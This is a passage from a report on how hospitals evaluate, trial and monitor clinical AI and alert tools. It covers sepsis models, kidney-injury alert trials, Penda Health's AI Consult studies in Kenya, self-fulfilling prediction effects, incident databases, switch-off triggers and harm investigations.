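A hospital also can't use hazard analysis to determine which of two models is more accurate, how a model performs on the hospital's own patients, or what PPV to expect at a given threshold. The first Epic model's AUROC varied widely between hospitals, and nobody could have predicted that from a workflow diagram.

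A hospital should test accuracy on its own records before starting hazard analysis. If the model fails, the hospital saves the hours it would have spent on the analysis. If the model passes, hazard analysis can help identify what else to measure. For example, if the analyst suspects that late charting will delay alerts, the hospital can rerun the accuracy test with realistic delays.

### Finding more hazards and preventing harm

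In *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)*, Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, who advocate hazard analysis, call it one of the most effective ways to prevent hazardous conditions. They write that experimental demonstrations have proven newer techniques effective in health care.

The cited demonstrations include Pawlicki's radiotherapy study and the analysis of alert rules at the VA. But Hindmarsh and colleagues counted no remedies in Pawlicki's study, and the VA analysts did not measure whether their work reduced harm to patients. Both studies show that analysts can find plausible hazards. To show that hazard analysis prevents harm, researchers would also have to show that hospitals fixed the problems and that fewer patients were harmed as a result.

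None of the studies described here compared patients' outcomes with and without a hazard analysis. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that many radiotherapy studies did not clearly report what the analysis had achieved. One of the 62 studies, by Yang and colleagues in 2015, compared an FMEA with a department's incident reports. Such a comparison can show whether a method predicts later problems, but not whether it prevents them.

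The recommended remedies are another reason for doubt. In the radiotherapy review, 62% of studies recommended new or changed procedures, 54% recommended more checks and 44% recommended training. Many of these remedies are among the less effective kinds or add to the workload. Few studies proposed redesigning the process to remove the source of a failure, and none discussed dropping checks that guarded against minor failures. Hindmarsh and colleagues think this is partly because adding a check is quicker than redesigning a process and only the vendor can change the equipment.

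Extra work can create new hazards on a busy ward. Suppose an analysis leads a hospital to add six checks to every sepsis alert, each taking 30 seconds. With 50 alerts a day, the checks would take two and a half hours of nursing time. Nurses would respond later to true alerts, and might start to tick off the checks without doing them. An analysis that lists more hazards could therefore leave patients worse off than one with a short list that leads to one good change, such as sending alerts to whoever is on duty.

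Hazard analysis can be useful even without outcome studies. If an ordering screen marks urgent antibiotics as routine, correcting the default will almost certainly get some patients treated sooner, and no trial is needed to justify it. The benefit is much less certain when the remedy is another reminder or training course. A hospital can limit the risk of adding work for little benefit by asking its analysts to propose a check to remove for every one they add, and by timing the work before and after the change.

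Since no method has been shown to protect patients better than the others, a hospital can reasonably choose the one that suits what it knows least about. FRAM is a good choice if managers don't know how nurses fit charting around their other work. STPA is better when several people and pieces of software can each start, stop or block a treatment. SHERPA suits a short task in which one slip could kill a patient, such as programming a pump. If staff already know FMEA, they can start with that, provided they look at every severe failure regardless of its risk priority number.

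### What the rules require

Rules in England require hospitals to do some of this work, while US rules mostly apply to the companies that make the software.

| Rule | Who it applies to | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Makers of medical devices | An international standard for finding hazards, controlling the risks and reviewing them once the device is in use |
| DCB0129 | Makers of health IT for the NHS in England | Clinical risk management, including a hazard log and a safety case |
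| DCB0160 | Organisations that deploy health IT in the NHS in England | The same kind of work for the local setting |
| FDA decision support guidance | Makers of clinical software in the US | Which decision support tools the FDA regulates as medical devices |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI in the EU | Duties that include risk management and human oversight, most of which do not apply yet |

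None of these rules obliges a hospital to use FMEA, STPA or FRAM in particular.

DCB0160 matters most to a hospital team because it makes the hospital responsible for hazards that arise locally. A manufacturer that follows ISO 14971 can't foresee every way hospitals will connect its product to their other systems. Jia and colleagues wrote their safety case to cover that gap. The problem of matching anonymous slides to patients shows why a regulator's approval isn't enough.

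A hospital can comply with the English standards on paper and still learn little. Habli and colleagues cite their earlier review of English practice, which found that hazards and controls were "rarely specific to the system and the clinical environment". This made them hard for clinicians to challenge. Habli and colleagues recommend linking each hazard to a clinical setting, a step in the patient's care and a function of the software. For example, "wrong dose" would become "wrong dose of insulin prescribed by an obstetrician for a pregnant woman with diabetes on the maternity ward". A pharmacist could then judge whether the proposed control would work on that ward.

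The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Those laws still apply in the meantime.

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, and FDA guidance explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. The review condition is sensible, but doctors who can check a recommendation may still accept it without doing so.

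Leveson and colleagues write that most US health IT is not explicitly required to have a safe design or safety certification, except for medical devices before they go on sale. Certification instead covers security, privacy, usability and data exchange. A US hospital can still ask a vendor for its hazard analysis before signing a contract, and check whether it covers anything that happens after an alert appears.

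## Trialling the tool in live care and monitoring it after launch

A hazard analysis predicts what might go wrong, and a hospital can check those predictions only by using the tool on real patients. Introducing the tool in stages puts fewer patients at risk from problems nobody predicted.

| Stage | What the hospital does | What it can learn | What it can't learn yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Runs the tool on live patients without showing staff the output | Accuracy on current patients, the number of alerts, faults in the data supply | How staff will respond |
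| Small supervised launch | Lets a few clinicians use the tool while observers watch | Delays, misunderstandings and workarounds | Whether patients do better |
| Controlled comparison | Gives the tool to some clinicians, wards or patients, chosen at random | Changes in care and in common outcomes | Rare harms, and habits that take years to form |
| Full use | Gives the tool to everyone and monitors it | Rare harms and slow changes | What would have happened without the tool |

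Hospitals can't assume that the manufacturer has already tested the tool this way. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Only six summaries reported a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes such as survival.

### Silent running

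Silent running is the best time to measure accuracy on the hospital's own patients, because staff can't yet react to the scores. The team can also find faults that don't show up in stored records, such as a laboratory feed that stops every night for maintenance. Measuring accuracy takes longer when the condition is rarer. A team at MetroHealth, which had about five cases of sepsis a day, would need about three weeks to collect 100 cases.

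Measured accuracy can still mislead even when the scores don't affect staff, because what staff do can change the scores. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, the order enters the record and may raise the score. According to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Epic's sepsis model was right 62% of the time on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. On data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, it gave higher risk scores to only 53% of the patients who got sepsis, little better than chance. A hospital should therefore also calculate accuracy using only the scores from before staff first acted.

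Silent running also raises an ethical problem, because the tool may correctly flag a patient whom staff have missed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. A young adult came in with chest pain and a fast pulse. A tool running silently produced several of its most serious alerts, calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician couldn't see them, and the patient died.

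Showing staff every alert would end the test. A hospital could instead have a senior nurse who doesn't work on the ward check the highest scores every hour and phone the ward if a patient seems to be in danger. The nurse should record each call so that the analysts know which patients' care the tool may have changed.

### A small supervised launch

In the next stage, a few clinicians use the tool with real patients while the hospital keeps all its usual checks in place. Penda's tool, AI Consult, shows why someone needs to watch these clinicians. It uses the language model GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes at several points in a visit. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell means there is advice, and a red pop-up shows a warning that the clinician must read before continuing.

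Penda's staff found several problems that an accuracy test would have missed:

- An early design checked the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it.
- Acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check of half-written notes, which could produce another red alert.
- Once many clinicians were using the tool at the same time, the responses slowed down too much to be useful. Penda learned this by watching clinicians at every clinic, and its engineers then cut the average response to under three seconds.
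- Some clinicians typed up the visit after the patient had already gone to collect the medicines.

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting studies at this early stage. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it covers clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials, and 151 experts helped to agree its content. The checklist in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. One item is a description of the intended users and how the tool will fit into the patient's care. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes two related guidelines for larger trials, SPIRIT-AI for the trial plan and CONSORT-AI for the report of the results.

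DECIDE-AI sets no standard for how safe a tool has to be, so a team could complete every item on the checklist for a dangerous tool. A hospital can use the checklist to question a vendor who offers pilot results. If the vendor can't say who used the tool, how often they overruled it and what went wrong, the pilot probably tested little besides accuracy.

A small launch also can't rule out rare harms. If none of 300 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100.

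### Deaths in a trial of kidney alerts

A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, so the groups should differ in little else. The hospital can randomise patients, clinicians or whole wards. If it randomises patients, a doctor who sees alerts for only some of hers may apply what she learns to the others. Randomising clinicians reduces this problem, although colleagues still talk to each other and share patients. Randomising wards separates the groups more, but a hospital with six wards has only six units to compare, and they may differ in many other ways.

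A trial at six hospitals affiliated with Yale University tested alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The alerts used a simple rule, not AI, to detect a rise in blood levels of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Doctors diagnose the condition from the same rise, so the alerts should rarely be wrong, which makes them a useful precedent for accurate AI tools.

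The trial included 6,030 patients, and clinicians received alerts for about half of them. NHS's *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* reports that within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. The difference could easily be due to chance. Physician's Weekly reports that in the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. If the alerts caused the whole difference, about one extra patient died for every 14 who had an alert.

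Chance may explain some or all of those deaths. Only two of the six hospitals showed the increase, and comparing several subgroups will sometimes produce a large difference by luck. The alerts also changed care only slightly, for example by prompting more urine and creatinine tests, so it is hard to see how they could have caused so many extra deaths. F. Perry Wilson, who led the trial, asked whether doctors had given too much intravenous fluid or become distracted, but told Medical Xpress (*Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks*, 2021) that there was no "one clear culprit". A non-teaching hospital that introduces a similar alert should still watch its own death rate closely.

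The researchers might never have noticed this without the random comparison. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a later trial report, lists 13 earlier studies of kidney alerts. Seven of the ten non-randomised studies reported better outcomes, but the three randomised trials were less favourable, and two of them found possible harm in some patients. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no link between alerts and fewer deaths. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury, but also with more dialysis.

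The content of an alert may matter more than its accuracy. Wilson's team next tested alerts only for patients taking a drug that could worsen the kidney injury, in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (2023). *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that more clinicians stopped the drugs and that one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. These alerts pointed to a specific action, while an alert that only names a diagnosis leaves the doctor to work out what to do. The benefit in one subgroup deserves the same caution as the deaths in the earlier trial.

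### Two studies of AI Consult in Kenya

After testing AI Consult, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The tool ran silently for the other half, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits between the two groups. They also had 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, check the notes from 5,666 of those visits for errors.

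The first month was an induction period with training but little follow-up. Penda then started coaching clinicians, appointed a colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how often they left serious alerts unresolved compared with their peers.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool, first month | Reduction with the tool, next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
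| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

If the study had stopped after a month, Penda could have concluded that the tool barely improved treatment, because clinicians were ignoring many of the alerts or not seeing them. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see it. By the end, the share had fallen to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

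It is unclear how much of the improvement came from coaching. Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its thresholds, and clinicians had more time to get used to it. The confidence intervals for treatment errors in the two periods overlap (–3.0% to 11.1% and 6.8% to 18.3%), so chance may account for part of the difference. A hospital that copies only the software may not get the later results.

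The drop in errors in the notes may overstate how much care improved. The tool encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 for colleagues without it. A reviewer might mark down a brief note even if the clinician did everything right. Pairs of reviewers also agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and helped analyse it.

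In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used a stronger test of care at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient and could revise it after getting advice from a language model. Doctors at the clinic saw and treated the same patients, and judged the two plans without knowing which was which. The team also used laboratory tests for common conditions, because the results don't depend on how well a plan is written.

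Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a larger trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. An expert panel judged that treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

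The adjusted result is in the opposite direction to the raw percentages, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 401. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

Several factors may explain why better notes did not lead to clearly better outcomes. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for improvement. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from the tool. Clinicians who had the tool in that study became less likely to trigger a red alert in the first place.

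Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They considered 92% safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought that only 28% of these decisions were justified. In this trial, clinicians seem to have ignored good advice much more often than they followed bad advice.

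*AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a press release from NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the research centres involved, emphasises the better decisions in its headline. A hospital should give more weight to treatment failure, because it was the trial's main outcome. The panel found no sign that the tool had caused any of the 27 hospital admissions and six deaths during the trial. But Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and that finding even modest differences in such events might take more than 100,000 patients.

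Both studies also excluded some visits in which interaction hazards are likely. Korom and colleagues excluded 1,166 visits in which a patient saw clinicians from both groups, mainly because of a handover at shift change. The later trial excluded 306 patients for a similar reason, and another 254 who saw more than one clinician from the same group. These exclusions kept the comparison clean, but the results provide little evidence about patients who pass from one clinician to another.

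### Studies without a random comparison group

Many hospitals compare patients before and after a launch because it is cheaper than a trial. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 study of Epic's sepsis model in one health system, made this comparison using 101,138 hospital encounters. Staff could see the model's output for the last 14,254, from August 21 to December 26, 2024. The researchers used records from about the previous 15 months to estimate what would have happened if staff had not had the output.

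| | Expected without the model | Observed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Long hospital stays | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Patients given antibiotics | 47.0% | 43.5% |

The figures are encouraging, especially the lower use of antibiotics, because many worry that sepsis alerts lead to unnecessary treatment. But the improvement looks too large for the model to have caused all of it. There were about 87 fewer deaths than expected in four months, a drop of a third, and many hospital deaths have nothing to do with sepsis. The share of patients with sepsis also fell, which suggests that the patients, or the way staff recorded diagnoses, had changed. The earlier period included a full winter, while the later one ended in December. The estimates of what would have happened without the model can't account for other changes that began around the same time as the launch.

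A study at two emergency departments in San Diego found a smaller and more believable effect. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared patients with sepsis treated before and after the hospitals introduced COMPOSER, a model that alerts nurses. It covered 6,217 patients in total. Deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms, according to HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes*. More patients also received the full set of recommended treatments, which may explain the lower death rate. However, the study ran from January 2021 to April 2023, when the Covid-19 pandemic was changing who came to hospital and how staff treated them.

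One hospital will rarely have enough patients to find out whether a tool saves lives. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sepsis deaths from 10% to 8%, a trial needs about 3,200 patients with sepsis in each group. At five cases a day, MetroHealth would need about three and a half years to enrol both groups. It could join a trial with other hospitals, or measure an outcome that changes sooner. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that patients got antibiotics faster in MetroHealth's randomised study of Epic's model in its emergency department. Faster antibiotics are a good sign in patients who have sepsis, but the hospital should also count how many patients without sepsis were treated needlessly.

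### When acting on predictions changes the accuracy

A hospital that keeps measuring a tool's accuracy after launch can draw the wrong conclusion about whether the tool is harming patients, because staff act on the predictions and their actions change what happens to the patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can harm patients while its accuracy stays the same or improves.

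Their example is palliative radiotherapy, which doctors give to people with advanced cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the people who would benefit most.

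Suppose 500 patients have fast-growing tumours and 500 have slow-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 40% of the patients with fast-growing tumours and 70% of the others survive for six months. The hospital then stops treating the patients with fast-growing tumours, and their survival falls to 20%. (These figures are invented.)

| | Fast-growing tumours | Slow-growing tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
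| Everyone treated | 200 survive, 300 die | 350 survive, 150 die | 0.65 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 100 survive, 400 die | 350 survive, 150 die | 0.75 |

The model gives only two different scores, and ties count as half, so the AUROC is the average of two percentages: the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, and the share of patients who died who had fast-growing ones. These were 64% and 67% when everyone was treated, and 78% and 73% afterwards. The apparent improvement arose only because the hospital widened the gap in survival between patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours, and 100 more people died than when everyone was treated.

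A tool's measured accuracy can fall because the tool is helping patients. Suppose a model flags 500 of 1,000 ward patients. Without extra care, 40% of the flagged patients would deteriorate, compared with 10% of the rest, which gives an AUROC of 0.70 and a PPV of 40%. Staff start treating flagged patients early, and only 20% of them deteriorate. As a result, 100 fewer patients deteriorate, but the AUROC falls to 0.60 and the PPV to 20%. A manager who saw only those two figures might conclude that the model had become less accurate and switch it off.

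Retraining the model on these new records could make things worse. Patients with the same warning signs would now seem to be at low risk, because the records show that few of them deteriorated. The retrained model might stop flagging them, and they would lose the care that had protected them.

Checking calibration helps a little. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, the model would still predict 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survived, so the hospital would see that something had changed. But calibration also worsens when staff prevent the outcome. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues' proof, a model that stays perfectly calibrated after launch has not improved treatment. Either staff treat the same patients as before, or their changes have no effect.

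The proofs cover a simple situation in which the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now follows the model strictly. Real treatment decisions are more complicated, so a hospital can't infer benefit or harm directly from a change in AUROC. It should track treatment and outcomes in each group of patients alongside accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising which clinicians have access to the model, so that the hospital can measure its effect on patients however accuracy changes.

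### What incident reports and recalls miss

Rare harms may appear only after a device has been used on thousands of patients, so regulators collect reports of problems from everyone who uses it. The FDA keeps a public database, MAUDE, of reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers submit most of the reports.

Researchers classified 266 reports about AI devices from 2015 to October 2021 and found that 82% involved data input. In most of these cases, a machine had failed to capture an image at all. Only 15 reports described faulty data, such as images with parts cut off. One model of mammography device accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

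Only 18 of the reports (7%) were about how people used a device, but 10 of them involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about the devices themselves. Use problems were therefore about four times as likely to involve harm. The true difference may be smaller, because people probably report a misunderstanding only when it hurts someone, but report a broken machine either way.

Five of the use problems involved an interaction hazard. People checked their heart with a home monitor during a heart attack, and it showed a normal rhythm. The reading may well have been right, because a heart attack doesn't always disturb the rhythm, but at least one person put off going to hospital as a result.

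The database is a poor guide to how often such events happen. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. No report included the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional. Both reports classified as deaths described deaths apparently unrelated to the device. Nobody recorded how often people used each device, so a device with many reports may be dangerous, or it may just be popular or have a careful manufacturer.

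The form leaves out much of what can go wrong with AI, because reporters have to classify an event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. Babic and colleagues point out that a model that slowly gets worse as the patient population changes, or that works poorly for one ethnic group, doesn't fit the usual idea of a malfunction. A correct alert that nobody answers doesn't fit it either. A nurse who finds an old alert on a dead patient's record may see a staffing problem and not think to report the software.

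Recalls come late and miss problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 by August 2024. Half of those recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation. The researchers searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Of the 31 devices with reported usage problems, 12 were later recalled, compared with 31 of the other 872. The link is plausible, but the adjusted estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

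A hospital therefore can't treat a clean record in these databases as evidence of safety. It needs its own monitoring, and an easy way for staff to report a near miss without first deciding whether the software caused it.

### Measures to track and when to switch off

Monitoring should cover the whole path from the data to the patient. For a sepsis tool, a hospital might start with the measures below. The triggers are examples, and each hospital should set its own using results from its silent running and supervised launch.

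| Measure | What a change could mean | Example trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an up-to-date score | The data supply or the server has failed | Below 95% for 30 minutes: tell the wards that the tool is down |
| Alerts per shift | A software update, different patients or a new laboratory test | Half or double the usual number for a day: investigate |
| Alerts followed by a proper check | Alert fatigue or too few staff | Below 80% for a week: add staff or change the threshold |
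| Time from alert to antibiotics, in patients with sepsis | The chain of people who respond has broken | One hour longer than usual for a week: test the chain |
| Patients with sepsis who had no alert | The model is missing more cases, or staff are waiting for alerts | Review every case that had a delay |
| Deaths and transfers to intensive care, by ward and patient group | Harm, or an unrelated change | More than chance is likely to explain: pause and review |

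Someone has to be responsible for these measures and have time to review them. The alert rules at the Department of Veterans Affairs had no such person. That person should also check a random sample of patients who had no alert. If staff look for sepsis mainly in flagged patients, they will find fewer of the cases the model misses, and its sensitivity will seem higher than it is.

Penda's measure of unresolved red alerts is worth copying because it rises whether clinicians don't see the alerts, don't read them or disagree with them. It was also somewhat related to the quality of care. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment and in 34% of those that ended with a green tick, so a green tick did not guarantee correct treatment. Penda ranked clinicians on this measure, but hospitals should be careful about doing the same, because a clinician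 may be able to clear an alert by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the treatment.

The trigger for an investigation should allow for chance variation in monthly counts. Suppose a hospital normally has five seriously delayed sepsis treatments a month. If it investigates whenever there are seven or more, it will have a false alarm about every four months. If it waits for ten or more, it will have one about every two and a half years. But if the true rate doubles to ten a month, the higher threshold has only a 54% chance of being reached in any one month, so the hospital will take about two months on average to notice. These calculations assume that delays occur independently. For deaths, most hospitals would probably prefer more false alarms to a slower response.

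Some faults justify switching the tool off without waiting for a monthly count. These include results that appear in the wrong patient's record, alerts that stop while the screen still looks normal, and an untested software update. The hospital should name someone on every shift with the authority to switch the tool off.

Switching the tool off also has risks. Staff who are used to it may take a screen without alerts as a sign that no patient has sepsis, so the hospital has to tell every ward that the tool is off and show this on the screen. The hospital also needs a backup method, such as having a nurse check vital signs against a paper score. Staff should practise this method occasionally, because clinicians who use a tool every day may have become slower at working without it.

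### Investigating a harm

Suppose a patient on a surgical ward dies of sepsis, and she got her first antibiotics six hours after an alert. It would be easy to blame the nurse who didn't answer it. An investigation that is meant to protect the next patient should go further:

1. On the same day, save the version of the model, the data it had, the score, the alert settings, and the times when people received and opened the alert.
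2. Build a timeline from the logs, the patient's record and the staff's own accounts. Include what staff were doing for other patients.
3. Run the same version of the model again on the data it had at the time, to find out whether there was a model error. If there was none, look at where the data came from and what happened after the alert.
4. Ask staff what they saw and why their decision made sense to them. A nurse may have closed the alert because the last 20 were false, or because the screen showed that a colleague had already opened it.
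5. Tell the patient's family what happened, and report the event to the manufacturer and, where the rules require it, to the regulator.
6. Search the logs for other patients with the same failure, including those who came to no harm.

More than one answer may be right. The model may have given a low score at 2 p.m., when the data already pointed to sepsis, and then a correct alert at 4 p.m. that went to a doctor who had gone home. The hospital would then have to fix both problems, because fixing only one might have saved this patient but would leave some patients like her unprotected.

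Investigators can't reconstruct what a clinician saw if the software didn't record it. During the first month at Penda, an infant with vomiting, a fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult produced several red alerts. The alerts recommended rechecking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably and the software did not record whether anyone had acknowledged them. Before launch, a hospital should test its logs by picking a few patients from the silent running and trying to reconstruct what staff would have seen.

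Searching for similar cases is often the most useful step in deciding what to fix. If a hospital finds in its logs that 30 other alerts went to doctors who had left the building, it should correct the roster that day, even if all 30 patients recovered.
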